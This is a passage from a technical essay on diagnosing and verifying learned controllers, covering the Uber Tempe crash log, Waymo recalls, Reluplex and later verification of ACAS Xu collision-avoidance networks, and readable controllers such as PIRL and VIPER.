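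After the pause, the system would brake at its limit of 7 m/s² only if that could still prevent the collision. At 19 m/s, stopping at that rate takes about 27 metres even if full braking starts at once, so the car sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown. Tempe police found that the car could brake at 0.92 g on that road, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres, ignoring the time the brakes take to act. Braking hard 1.2 seconds before impact would probably have made the collision much slower than the recorded 39 mph (63 km/h).

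Uber relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but no alert sounded when the pause began. She had looked down 23 times in the previous three minutes, and her last long glance began 6 seconds before impact and lasted 5 seconds. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that displayed information from the driving system. The data showed no interaction with the tablet in the last 19 minutes of the trip, and streaming records showed a television programme playing on her account.

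The NTSB named the operator's distraction by her phone as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators among the contributing factors. Uber had cut the crew from two people to one a few months earlier, and it switched off Volvo's emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving. The board expected a developmental system to have faults, so it also asked why nothing else had prevented the crash, which even a good explanation of the software could not answer.

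### Why investigators could read the log

Uber's system had separate modules for labelling objects, predicting their paths and planning the car's movement. The modules passed each other results in terms people use for traffic, and the car logged these results with timestamps. Investigators could therefore compare the log with the design. For example, the rule about tracking history explains the stationary prediction at 2.6 seconds.

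The planning data show that the car began slowing for a right turn at the next junction, under a plan made 3.6 seconds before impact. It slowed from 44.7 mph to 39 mph in the last 2.7 seconds. The speed record alone would have misled investigators, because the slowing looks like a late reaction to the woman.

Investigators also depended on Uber for the most important data, the object labels and predicted paths. They checked the car's recorded movements against Volvo's control modules, but those modules held neither. UN rules for automated cars and European guidance for aviation now address what such systems must record. Uber's timeline shows when the label changed from "bicycle" to "other", but not what in the lidar data caused the change. When a trained network supplies the labels, finding that cause requires examining the network itself.

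### The same crash with one network

An end-to-end system uses a single trained network to turn sensor data directly into steering and braking. If Uber's car had worked this way, its log could still have contained the camera images, the speed and every command. Investigators would have known when the woman came into view and where the operator was looking. But the log would have had no label for the woman, no predicted path for her and no point at which the software identified a coming collision. The slowdown for the right turn would have appeared as a series of braking commands with no stated purpose.

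Investigators could have learned more by replaying the last six seconds through the frozen network, provided Uber had kept the exact software version, the full sensor data and anything the network carried over from earlier images. They could then have removed the bicycle or added a crosswalk to see whether the car braked. Atrey and colleagues used the same approach when they altered the displayed score in Amidar. If the car braked once the bicycle was removed, that would be good evidence that the bicycle mattered, as long as the edited images were realistic.

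Developers would probably respond to that finding by adding recordings of people pushing bicycles and retraining the network, because the finding would not lead them to a rule they could correct. They would then have to recheck the network's behaviour in other situations.

Developers could give the network a second output that names objects, so its log would look more like Uber's. That output would faithfully explain the steering only if the steering depended on it.

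Splitting the software into modules does not necessarily make a car safer. In the Tempe crash, when the software changed an object's label, it ignored the positions that the sensors had already measured for that object. A network that goes straight from images to steering has no label to change, so it could not fail in exactly this way. But it might have faults that are just as serious and much harder to find.

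### Waymo's repair for school buses

When a US manufacturer recalls vehicles, it describes the defect and the remedy on a standard form for the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reported that its driverless cars stopping for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.

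The field for the cause is blank on the school-bus recall form, and the same field contains only "NR" in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034*, on Waymo's earlier recall over collisions with chains and gates. But Waymo gave a detailed cause elsewhere on the school-bus form. Its software has a feature that keeps cars from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. While a car waited for a school bus, the software could classify the car as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, and the car would move off. The feature already existed, but the behaviour appeared only with a release dated 20 August 2025, which changed how the software predicted what other road users would do.

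This explanation is about as specific as the one for Tempe. It identifies the release, the function that changed and the two priorities that conflicted. It also suggests that Waymo's engineers can inspect the software's predictions separately from its driving decisions. With an end-to-end network, they could still have replayed the same scenes through successive releases and found that the August version drove on where the previous one waited. That finding would have justified withdrawing the release, but they would not have learned from it what to repair.

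Waymo said much less about how it checked the repair. The new software no longer prioritised clearing the way over waiting for the bus, and Waymo installed it on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November 2025, "following successful validation". The form does not explain what the validation involved. The update also changed other behaviour around school buses, so even a clear improvement would not confirm the diagnosis.

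Waymo's cars continued to pass stopped school buses illegally in Austin, Texas, after the company assured the school district that software updates would solve the problem. The district counted five such incidents in a letter described by The Robot Report. Waymo, quoted in FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars illegally passing school buses*, said that the mid-November updates had made its cars better than human drivers at stopping for school buses. That may be true, but cars can outperform human drivers on average and still sometimes pass stopped buses.

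NHTSA opened a new inquiry in November 2026. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after November 2025, when Waymo said every affected car had the repair. The agency will assess whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

The repair may have helped despite this count. The period after it may have been much longer than the two months in which the faulty release was in wide use, and nobody has published how many buses the cars encountered. Waymo says its cars have received no citations since March (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026), but a violation leads to a citation only if someone notices and reports it.

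The continuing incidents show that the repair was incomplete. Waymo may have diagnosed one fault correctly and missed another that produces the same behaviour, or the repair may not have worked in every situation. The NTSB is separately investigating incidents in Austin in January 2026 and has not yet determined their probable cause.

### Cars in closed freeway lanes

Waymo's explanation for its freeway incidents was less specific. In April 2026, six of its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May, seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it could find and address the root causes. In the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), dated 17 June, the company attributed the behaviour to giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards "and/or failing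 to recognize the construction zone".

Those faults need different repairs. A car that doesn't recognise the cones needs better perception, while one that recognises them but still drives between them needs different priorities. In a modular system, the log should show which fault each car had. The "and/or" might mean that different cars had different faults or that Waymo had not determined which fault was responsible. The filing does not match either fault to particular incidents.

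In its first filing, Waymo promised software improvements in general terms. The amended version, submitted to NHTSA on 2 July, listed better recognition of construction zones, higher priority for them, and lower speed when a car may already be inside one. Waymo also changed its operations to identify planned closures better and allow more remote assistance. Slowing down and calling for help are sensible precautions when the diagnosis is uncertain, because they can reduce the danger whichever fault let the car enter the zone. Waymo began returning cars to freeways on 25 June, and the amended filing still did not describe any test of the repair.

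The incidents resumed in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Around the same time, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were holding back freeway traffic, and briefly drove on the shoulder.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. In KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, a department spokesperson said the latest incidents followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions. Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo then stopped freeway rides in all its markets, although the order applied only in California.

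Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November. One, for cars entering closed freeway lanes, covers 4,488 vehicles and has no final remedy. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), Waymo said that in unusual circumstances a car may enter a closed lane and keep driving, but the reason is not given. For now Waymo has stopped freeway trips, which prevents the danger without anyone knowing the cause and is easy to verify.

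The other recall concerns intersections where police or emergency workers direct traffic. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's directions until something temporarily blocked the officer from view. Waymo finished that software update on 6 November, before it filed the recall. If the car moved because it lost sight of the officer, the fault resembles the one in Tempe, where the software also failed to use something it had already observed. Waymo's public description is too brief to confirm this.

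### Testing whether a repair works

At the NTSB's prompting, Uber simulated the crash with its revised software, which kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, allowed for pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and no longer paused before emergency braking. In the simulation, the software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 88 metres away, and the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided her.

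The simulation shows that the revised software can handle the crash that prompted the revision, but not which change was responsible or how the car would respond to someone walking at a different speed or angle. Removing the pause could also have brought back the false alarms that Uber had feared. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from 45 mph before the crash.

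Volvo tested its own emergency brake, which had been switched off in Tempe, by simulating 20 variations of the woman's speed and direction. The brake avoided a collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Testing many variations is better than replaying the crash once, but Volvo assumed that the sensors worked ideally, so the results are only weak evidence of how reliably the brake would have detected a woman with a bicycle at night.

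Regulators do not always require even this much. The recall form has a field for Waymo's description of its remedy but none for test results. After an earlier Waymo recall over flooded roads, NHTSA asked for an amended report because Waymo had not yet described its final remedy. California's order is stricter, requiring Waymo to show that its corrective action is effective before it returns to freeways.

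That could take a lot of testing for rare failures. To be 95% confident that a car illegally passes fewer than one in 10,000 stopped school buses, a regulator would need about 30,000 independent encounters without a violation, by the same calculation as for the 3,000 test approaches earlier. A few dozen replayed incidents would be far too few, even if the car handled every one correctly.

A good diagnosis makes testing more efficient because testers know where to look. Based on Waymo's explanation, they would test scenes in which its car might seem to be blocking a bus, perhaps with a city bus waiting behind the car. But violations continued after the repair, so they should also test scenes with a school bus on an otherwise empty road, where that explanation gives no reason to expect a failure.

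## Proving safety properties of neural networks for aircraft collision avoidance

Road tests take a long time to find rare failures because each encounter checks only one situation. A mathematical proof can cover every situation within a stated range, without anyone having to understand the controller. In 2017 researchers produced such proofs for an experimental aircraft controller.

### A table of advice turned into 45 networks

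ACAS Xu is a system that keeps drones from colliding with other aircraft. It gives one of five pieces of advice: "clear of conflict" (carry on), weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. A weak turn is 1.5 degrees a second and a strong turn is 3. Its designers calculated the best advice for a huge number of encounters in advance and stored the results in a table. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) puts this table at more than 2 GB, while *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (Christensen, Stefani and colleagues, 2026) cites a current flight computer with only 512 MB of memory. Researchers therefore trained neural networks to reproduce the table's advice in less than 3 MB.

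Seven quantities describe an encounter: the distance to the intruder, its bearing, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of the two aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The developers chose nine values for the time, combined them with the five possible pieces of previous advice, and trained a separate network for each of the 45 combinations. Each network passes the other five quantities through 300 intermediate units in six layers and scores each piece of advice, and the system selects the one with the lowest score.

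Engineers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues thought this was not enough for the networks, because a fault could lie between any two of the simulated cases.

### How Reluplex searches for a violation

Reluplex, the method that Katz and colleagues devised, starts from a property that someone has written as limits on the network's inputs and outputs. One property concerns an intruder that is close, straight ahead and flying towards the drone. Its limits on the inputs are:

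- a distance of 1,500 to 1,800 feet;
- a bearing within 0.06 radians (about 3.4 degrees) of straight ahead;
- a relative heading of at least 3.10 radians, which is almost exactly opposite;
- speeds of at least 980 feet per second for the drone and 960 for the intruder.

Within these limits, "clear of conflict" must never have the lowest score. Reluplex searches for a counterexample, meaning inputs within the limits for which "clear of conflict" scores no higher than any of the four turns. Finding one disproves the property, and showing that none exists proves it.

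All these conditions are linear, and so is most of the network's arithmetic. Each unit computes a weighted sum and then applies ReLU, max(0, *x*), which leaves a positive number unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. If it were known which case applied to each unit, the network would reduce to linear equations and inequalities, and the simplex method, a standard algorithm for such problems, could find a solution or show that there is none. But 300 units have 2³⁰⁰ combinations of cases, roughly a 1 followed by 90 zeros, which is too many to check one by one.

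Reluplex avoids most of these combinations by delaying the choice between a unit's two cases. It first finds values that satisfy all the other constraints, even if some units' outputs are inconsistent with their inputs, and then repairs those units one by one. It splits a unit into its two cases only after five repairs have failed to fix it. It also keeps narrowing the range of values each unit can take, which often rules out one of the cases. Katz and colleagues often found that after they had split about 10% of the units, the narrower ranges determined the case for all the others.

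Their paper illustrates the search with a tiny network that has one input *x*, two units and one output *y*:

first unit = max(0, *x*)

second unit = max(0, −*x*)

*y* = first unit + second unit

Suppose the property is that *y* stays below 0.5 whenever *x* is between 0 and 1. To look for a violation, Reluplex starts with every value at zero and raises *y* to 0.5. Since *y* is the sum of the two units' outputs, it raises the first unit's output to 0.5 as well. That output no longer matches the unit's input, which is still zero, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5, and *x* with it. The second unit then receives −0.5 and outputs zero. All the values are now consistent, so Reluplex has found a counterexample, *x* = 0.5, without splitting either unit into cases.

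Now suppose the property is that *y* never reaches 1.5 when *x* is between −1 and 1. Each unit can output anything from 0 to 1, so these ranges alone would allow *y* to reach 2. Reluplex might try 0.75 for both units. To get 0.75 from the first unit, *x* must be 0.75, but then the second unit outputs zero and *y* falls to 0.75. Repairing the second unit spoils the first. After a few such attempts, Reluplex splits the first unit:

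- If *x* is zero or more, the first unit outputs *x* and the second outputs zero, so *y* is at most 1.
- If *x* is zero or less, the first unit outputs zero and the second outputs −*x*, so *y* is again at most 1.

Neither case reaches 1.5, which proves the property for every *x* in the range. Splitting the first unit also settled the second, so two cases were enough instead of four. (A decision tree is easier to check because its branches are already separate cases.)

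The same method could determine whether the example car brakes for a stopped lorry 65 metres ahead at 30 m/s. A tester could require braking to have the highest score at every speed from 29 to 30 m/s and every gap from 57 to 67 metres, a range in which the written rule always calls for braking. The network's eight ReLU units can each be active or inactive, giving at most 256 combinations to check. The written rule contains *v*², which is not linear, so the tester would need many such ranges of speed and gap to cover it.

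### The results in 2017

Postponing the splits made a large difference. Katz and colleagues gave eight simple questions about two of the networks to five existing solvers, with a limit of four hours. The best answered three and two answered none, while Reluplex answered all eight, taking 93 seconds at most. Katz and colleagues then tested ten realistic properties, with these results:

| Property | Networks tested | Result | Total time |
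|---|---|---|---|
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" scores at most 1,500 | 45 | Held on 41, unfinished on 4 | 110 hours |
| Distant, much slower intruder: "clear of conflict" never scores worst | 36 | Held on 1, violated on 35 | 23 hours |
| Intruder close ahead, flying towards the drone: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all | 8 hours |
| Intruder close ahead, flying away more slowly: never "clear of conflict" | 42 | Held on all | 3 hours |
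| Intruder near, approaching from the left: "strong right" | 1 | Held | 5 hours |
| Intruder sufficiently far away: "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 50 hours |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |
| Nearby intruder after "weak right": "strong left" | 1 | Held | 28 hours |
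| Distant intruder after "strong left": "clear of conflict" | 1 | Held | 6 hours |

The 171 checks produced 130 proofs and 36 counterexamples, and five did not finish. The finished ones took about ten days of computing.

The counterexample after "weak left" exposed a real fault: the network's advice for that input disagreed with the original table. The developers planned to retrain the network. Simulations had already revealed the same discrepancy, so this fault doesn't show that Reluplex finds faults that testing misses. But Reluplex also produced 130 proofs, which simulations could not have supplied.

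Katz and colleagues report that the 35 violations of the "never scores worst" property, by contrast, were later judged acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice, so after advising a turn they may still favour turning when the intruder is far away. Reluplex had correctly found violations of the property as written, but only someone who knew how the system was meant to behave could decide whether they mattered.

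### Verification tools in 2026

Researchers now compare tools for this work in an annual competition. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools settled all 186 ACAS Xu cases within the limit of 116 seconds per case, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. The cases cover the same ten properties, with the first four now tested on all 45 networks.

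Reluplex took more than two and a half hours per network on average to prove the limit of 1,500 on the "clear of conflict" score, and it left four networks unfinished. PyRAT, one of the three tools, proved the limit for each of the 45 networks in under three seconds. The proof that had taken 50 hours now takes about ten seconds. The strong-turn property, which Reluplex could not settle, is false, and the winning tool, α,β-CROWN, found a counterexample in 0.37 seconds. Some of this speed comes from graphics processors, but the methods have changed too. The best tools calculate the range of values each layer can produce from the previous layer's range, and split a case only when the result is too wide to decide the property, as with the limit of 2 in the tiny network.

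Most of the 47 violations have little bearing on safety. Six come from three networks that Katz and colleagues deliberately excluded when they tested the two properties about an intruder close ahead. Those networks apply when the previous advice was "clear of conflict" and the aircraft will not lose vertical separation for at least a minute, so "clear of conflict" can be the right advice even when the intruder is close. Another 39 violate the "never scores worst" property. Only the other two, both at large vertical separation, remain unexplained.

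The explanation for the 39 violations is also incomplete. Five of them occur in networks whose previous advice was "clear of conflict", which Katz and colleagues did not test for this property. A preference for repeating the previous advice cannot explain why these networks score "clear of conflict" worst. The behaviour may still be harmless, because the drone in this property flies fast enough to reach the intruder's position in about 50 seconds, so a turn might be reasonable. To find out whether it is, a developer would have to compare the counterexamples with the original table, because a verification tool finds inputs that break a property but does not explain the network's choice.

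### Requirements that nobody can write for pixels

Proving these properties did not require an explanation of the ACAS Xu networks, but someone had to write the requirements. This was fairly easy because the inputs are quantities that people already have names for. For example, "the intruder is close and straight ahead" becomes a limit on distance and a limit on bearing.

A neural network that processes camera images receives only brightness values. Even a tiny colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 of them, and nobody can write a set of limits on those values that picks out the images with a pedestrian ahead. The pedestrian could be near or far, in a dark coat or half hidden by a van. Engineers train networks to recognise pedestrians because they can't define "pedestrian ahead" exactly in terms of pixels.

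Researchers often prove local robustness instead, which means that the network's answer for one image stays the same when every pixel changes by up to a small amount. Tools can now do this for some very large networks. In the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN proved robustness in all 18 cases for an image classifier with 138 million weights, although some cases allowed only a single pixel to change. For three networks that recognise traffic signs, no tool proved robustness in any of the 45 cases, and α,β-CROWN found violations in 36.

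Local robustness is useful against slight noise or deliberate tampering, but it falls far short of a traffic requirement. If the original answer is wrong, the proof shows only that the network is consistently wrong. And a pedestrian who takes one step sideways changes many pixels by far more than these proofs allow. One set of competition problems describes the change physically, as a camera movement, but the example distance Ladner and colleagues give is a hundredth of a millimetre.

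Another approach puts a generator network in front of the network being tested. The generator draws a road scene with a vehicle at a distance the tester chooses, and four more numbers control the rest of the picture. The network under test then estimates the distance from the image. Together they form one network with five inputs, so the tester can again write a requirement in ordinary terms: if the vehicle is within a certain range of distances, the estimate must fall within a slightly wider range. In 2026 the best tools determined whether the requirement held in 20 of 21 such cases, and found that 12 violated it.

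These proofs cover only the images the generator can produce. Four numbers cannot represent every kind of weather, lighting and vehicle on a real road, and no proof about the two networks can show that the generator's images are realistic. Testers would have to check their realism against real images, so they would still depend on sampling.

Engineers can also limit the proof to the part of the system that acts on what the sensors have recognised. The ACAS Xu proofs do this by assuming that the distance and bearing are correct, but that assumption can fail. In Tempe, a proof that Uber's planning software always brakes for a pedestrian in its path would not have helped, because the car never labelled the woman it hit as a pedestrian.

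### Properties nobody thought to write

Even with convenient inputs, the ten properties do not cover most encounters. The property about an intruder flying towards the drone applies only when the two aircraft are at most 1,800 feet apart and closing at 1,940 feet per second or more. They would meet in less than a second, during which a strong turn changes the drone's heading by less than three degrees. The proof rules out an absurd piece of advice at the last moment, but it does not cover the same encounter ten seconds earlier, when good advice could still prevent a collision.

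Christensen and colleagues avoid having to think of properties by requiring the networks to agree with the original table at every point. They use two simplified, openly available systems, one for horizontal and one for vertical advice. After training the networks, they run every table entry through them and store the entries the networks get wrong in a small correction table. In use, the system looks in the correction table first and runs a network only if it finds nothing there. They call this combination a Safety Net.

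The horizontal networks were right on 99.65% of about 2.2 million entries, and the complete system takes up less than 5 MiB. The vertical networks were right on 97.77% of about 36 million entries, and their complete system needs 223 MiB, nearly all of it to store corrections. More accurate networks make the system smaller, but even with a poor network, the system gives the right advice once all the network's errors are in the correction table.

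The guarantee applies only at the points in the table. A real encounter nearly always falls between them, and the system then uses the nearest point. Christensen and colleagues describe an earlier version of the idea that used verification tools to check whole regions between points, but only for a simplified problem with fixed speeds. Agreement with the table also does not show that the table's advice is good. Checking every entry is feasible only because each network has three or four inputs. It would be impossible for a network that takes 32-by-32 colour images, because there are 256³⁰⁷² possible images.

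Most of the ten properties also concern a single piece of advice, but whether aircraft collide depends on the sequence of advice and on how the aircraft respond. Katz and colleagues did not prove that following the networks' advice avoids collisions, and left that to future work. Other researchers have since proved properties of this kind for the simplified systems.

### From the proof to the running code

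A proof usually treats the network's numbers as exact, but a computer rounds them. When two scores are almost equal, rounding can change which one is lower, so the program on the aircraft may give different advice from the network in the proof. Verification tools also round their calculations. Reluplex measured its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and corrected it when it grew too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this does not guarantee a correct result.

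One of their results may be wrong. They reported violations of the "never scores worst" property on 35 of 36 networks, but the 2026 tools found violations on 34 of the same 36 and proved the property for the other two. Rounding could explain the difference, and so could a small change made in converting the networks to the competition's file format.

The competition's organisers had the same problem. They check each counterexample by running it through the network, but when the scores are very close, the result can depend on the software that runs the network, so in 2026 they fixed the exact software version. This makes their decisions repeatable, but an aircraft will use different software and hardware.

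The tools also make mistakes. Eight of the 13 in the 2026 competition gave at least one answer that was wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and α,β-CROWN gave one such answer. Vibecheck, which came second, gave none, although its developers had an AI coding assistant write it over two months. A regulator can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but usually has to trust a tool that reports no violation. Ladner and colleagues list proofs that another program can check as a long-term goal for the tools.

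The ordinary code around the networks also needs checking, because proofs about the individual networks do not cover it. For example, if the aircraft will lose vertical separation in seven seconds, a program must choose between the network for five seconds and the one for ten.

### Declaring the conditions a proof must cover

A proof applies only to the conditions it covers, so testers need to know the system's operational design domain. Of the ten ACAS Xu properties, only the strong-turn property spans the full range of all five inputs, and it is false. Christensen and colleagues use a simplified horizontal system that fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, about 118 knots, while the standards for the real system go up to 600 knots. They estimate that a table for the full range would have about 1.2 billion entries per network instead of 53,792.

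Europe's aviation regulator requires developers to define this domain but does not prescribe how. *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, Christensen and colleagues, 2025; published in a journal in February 2026) proposes a method. Developers first describe who will use the system and for what, then list the conditions in which the whole system must operate. Next, they break the system into functions and derive a more detailed domain for the learned part, with the range and distribution of each parameter. They can then check whether the training data are complete and decide what should happen when an input falls outside the domain. Werner and colleagues tried the method on a neural collision-avoidance system and obtained a more detailed domain than earlier attempts had.

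Their domain includes weather, time of day and the pilot's reaction time, according to Christensen and colleagues, whose own domain lists only the ranges of the network's inputs. Christensen and colleagues treat the two domains as equivalent for their purposes. That is reasonable when the aim is to reproduce a table. But a pilot who reacts slowly can collide with another aircraft even when the advice is good, and a proof about the network alone cannot account for this because reaction time is not one of the network's inputs.

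*Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) instead derives the domain from recorded data. It uses collision avoidance as a test case because aviation standards already define the operating conditions, so researchers can compare the derived domain with the official one. For a system without such a standard, they would have no independent list to check for conditions missing from the data.

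## Controllers learned as decision trees and short programs

The ACAS Xu proofs covered only the properties that someone had written down, and the networks remained hard to read. Some researchers instead train controllers that people can read, such as small decision trees or a few lines of code. A tester can search a readable controller for behaviour that nobody thought to forbid, and verification tools can usually check it faster.

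### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, warned that explaining black boxes instead of replacing them would probably perpetuate bad practice. Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) argue in *Interpretable Machine Learning* that many post hoc explanations are simple models that approximate complicated ones. If the simple model matched the complicated one everywhere, engineers could use it instead, so if they still need the black box, the explanation must be wrong somewhere. When an output looks odd, they have two models to troubleshoot and may not be able to tell which is at fault.

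Other explanations are correct but leave out too much. Rudin and colleagues compare a saliency map to an estate agent who says that a house's price depends on its roof and back garden but doesn't explain how. Similarly, the Amidar maps correctly marked the displayed score as important but didn't show how it affected the agent's actions.

Rudin and colleagues' main example of a misleading explanation is COMPAS, a secret formula that US courts use to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica built an approximation of it in which race was important, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin and colleagues call this faulty logic, because a variable can matter in the approximation without mattering in the original. They add that COMPAS seems no more accurate than a very small decision tree with a couple of variables.

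That last point matters most for their argument, because people usually defend black boxes by saying that readable models perform worse. Rudin and colleagues find no scientific evidence of a general trade-off. For many problems, many different models have almost the same error, and the more of these models there are, the more likely it is that some are readable. Developers who can read a model also notice mistakes in the data, and correcting those improves accuracy. Rudin and colleagues would accept a black box for low-stakes decisions such as advertising, but not in a self-driving car, however reliable it was, because the car's vision system might malfunction and cause a crash that nobody could explain.

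The criticism of post hoc explanations is convincing, and the Delft study supports it: the study's straight-line reading of the autopilot was wrong for two of three manoeuvres. The claim about performance is less well supported for controllers. Its evidence comes mostly from tables of medical or criminal records and from image classification, where one answer doesn't affect the next case. A controller's action changes the situation it meets next, so small errors can accumulate. Rudin and colleagues themselves list interpretable reinforcement learning among ten open challenges.

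### A short program that imitates a racing driver

Verma, Murali and colleagues (2018), in *Programmatically Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, looked for short programs that could drive a car in the racing simulator TORCS. Their framework, PIRL, works like this:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a neural network to drive. The network serves as a teacher.
2. A person writes a sketch, which limits the form the program can take. In TORCS the sketch allows if-then-else rules that choose between standard feedback formulas, but leaves the conditions and all the numbers open.
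3. The teacher drives a lap, and the search looks for programs whose commands are close to the teacher's. It tries several in the simulator and starts from the best.
4. The program drives a lap. For every situation it gets into, the software records what the teacher would have done there.
5. The search tries programs with a similar structure, shorter ones first, tunes their numbers, and keeps the one closest to the teacher on all the records so far. Steps 4 and 5 repeat until the driving stops improving.

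Step 4 is necessary because a good driver's records contain no examples of how to recover from heading into a wall. When the researchers left out Step 4, twelve hours of searching found no program that could finish a lap. The search also failed without the sketch.

Here is the steering program that PIRL found on a track called Aalborg, rewritten in ordinary notation:

steering = 0.97 × (0 − *p*₀) + 0.05 × [(0 − *p*₀) + (0 − *p*₁) + … + (0 − *p*₄)] + 49.98 × (*p*₁ − *p*₀)

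The latest reading of the car's position across the track is *p*₀, with zero at the centre line, and *p*₁ to *p*₄ are the four readings before it. The program steers the car towards the centre line, and steers harder the further away the car is. It steers a little more if the car has been off to the same side for a while. If the car is already moving sideways, the program steers against that movement.

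Suppose the car has been at 0.100 for five readings. The first two terms are −0.097 and −0.025, the third is zero, and the car steers back with a command of −0.122. If the car has moved from 0.108 to 0.100 in steps of 0.002, the third term is +0.100 and the total is only −0.023, so the car hardly steers because it is already returning.

The program for the accelerator is almost as short. It sets a target engine speed of 0.44, on a scale from 0 to 1, when the car is within 0.001 of the centre line, and 0.40 everywhere else. Together, the two programs use two of the 29 available sensors, so a reader can tell which inputs matter without using SHAP. The reader can also see that neither program uses information about the road ahead, so the car cannot slow down for a bend before reaching it and would not react to a stopped vehicle.

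This probably helps explain the lap times. On the easier of two tracks, the program took 61.6 seconds against the network's 54.3. On Aalborg it took 2 minutes 39 seconds against 1 minute 50, which is 45% longer. But the program completed all four tracks it had not trained on, while the network crashed on every one. When the position and engine-speed sensors failed half the time on the easier track, the program drove almost 2 km before crashing and the network drove 21 metres. The program may be more robust partly because it drives more slowly.

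Verma and colleagues also used standard software-verification tools to prove properties of the programs, which they thought impractical for their network. For the accelerator, they proved that if the last six engine-speed readings change by less than 0.006 in total, the command changes by less than 0.49 from one step to the next. They report a similar result for steering, with a limit of 0.11, but neither of the steering programs they print satisfies it. If the car's position stays constant and then jumps by 0.005, the third term of the Aalborg program alone changes the command by 0.25. The limit may be a misprint, or they may have checked another version. Either way, a reader can find the problem in a minute with a calculator, which would be impossible with their network.

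### Trees that copy the decisions that matter most

A decision tree selects an action through a series of yes-or-no tests, each comparing an input with a threshold. In *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018) chose trees mainly because existing tools can verify them quickly. Their method, VIPER, trains a tree to copy a neural network, the teacher, which also labels the states that the tree reaches. Each round fits a new tree to all the labeled states collected so far, and VIPER keeps the best tree at the end.

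VIPER differs in how much weight it gives each record. An ordinary copying method counts every disagreement with the teacher equally, although some hardly matter and others cause a crash. VIPER gives each state the weight

*w*(*s*) = *V*(*s*) − min *Q*(*s*, *a*)

where *V*(*s*) is the total reward the teacher expects from state *s* onwards, and the minimum is the reward it expects after the worst available action. In the example car, suppose that at 30 metres and 20 m/s the teacher expects −2 from braking, −6 from steering and −60 from continuing. The weight is −2 − (−60) = 58. With 200 metres of clear road, it expects 0 from continuing and −1 from either of the others, so the weight is 1. VIPER then draws a training set in proportion to the weights. The record at 30 metres is 58 times as likely to be drawn as the one on the clear road, and most of the tree's branches end up where a wrong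 action is expensive.

The weighting makes the trees much smaller. In the game Pong, VIPER needed a tree with 769 nodes (questions and actions together) to win every point, while the same procedure with equal weights needed 7,967.

Bastani and colleagues' most complete proof is for a simplified Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. A tree with 31 nodes played perfectly in testing, but a solver found a starting position near the edge of the screen from which the paddle oscillates and can miss the ball. The researchers examined the case by hand, found a region where the tree's action was clearly bad, and added one check at the top of the tree to correct it. The solver then took less than five seconds to prove that the repaired tree never misses. The proof assumes that the ball moves without friction and that its vertical speed never falls too low.

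The teacher network did not fail from that position, so copying had introduced the fault. The researchers could not tell whether the network had faults of its own. A developer therefore has to choose between a network that may have undetected faults and a tree with a known fault that one extra rule could fix. For a safety-critical machine, the tree seems the better choice, provided that someone runs the check.

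Their other proofs are narrower. One concerns cart-pole, a standard exercise in which a cart moves to keep a pole upright. A tree with a single question got a perfect score, and the solver proved that the pole stays up, but only for the first ten time steps and with simplified physics. When the researchers tried to prove that the cart and pole would settle at the target position, they found that neither the tree nor its teacher was stable, because the reward had only required the pole not to fall. A readable copy can make such a fault easier to find but does not remove it, so they needed a different teacher.

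For full Pong, calculating how far the inputs could change before the tree chose another action took under three seconds for each of five states. On a separately trained network, Reluplex took between 12 and 649 seconds for four of the states and did not finish the fifth within an hour. Verification tools for networks have improved a lot since then, so the gap is probably smaller now.

### Training the tree itself

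PIRL and VIPER both approximate a neural network. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduces the Interpretable Continuous Control Tree (ICCT), which is trained directly with reinforcement learning, so there is no original network for it to differ from.

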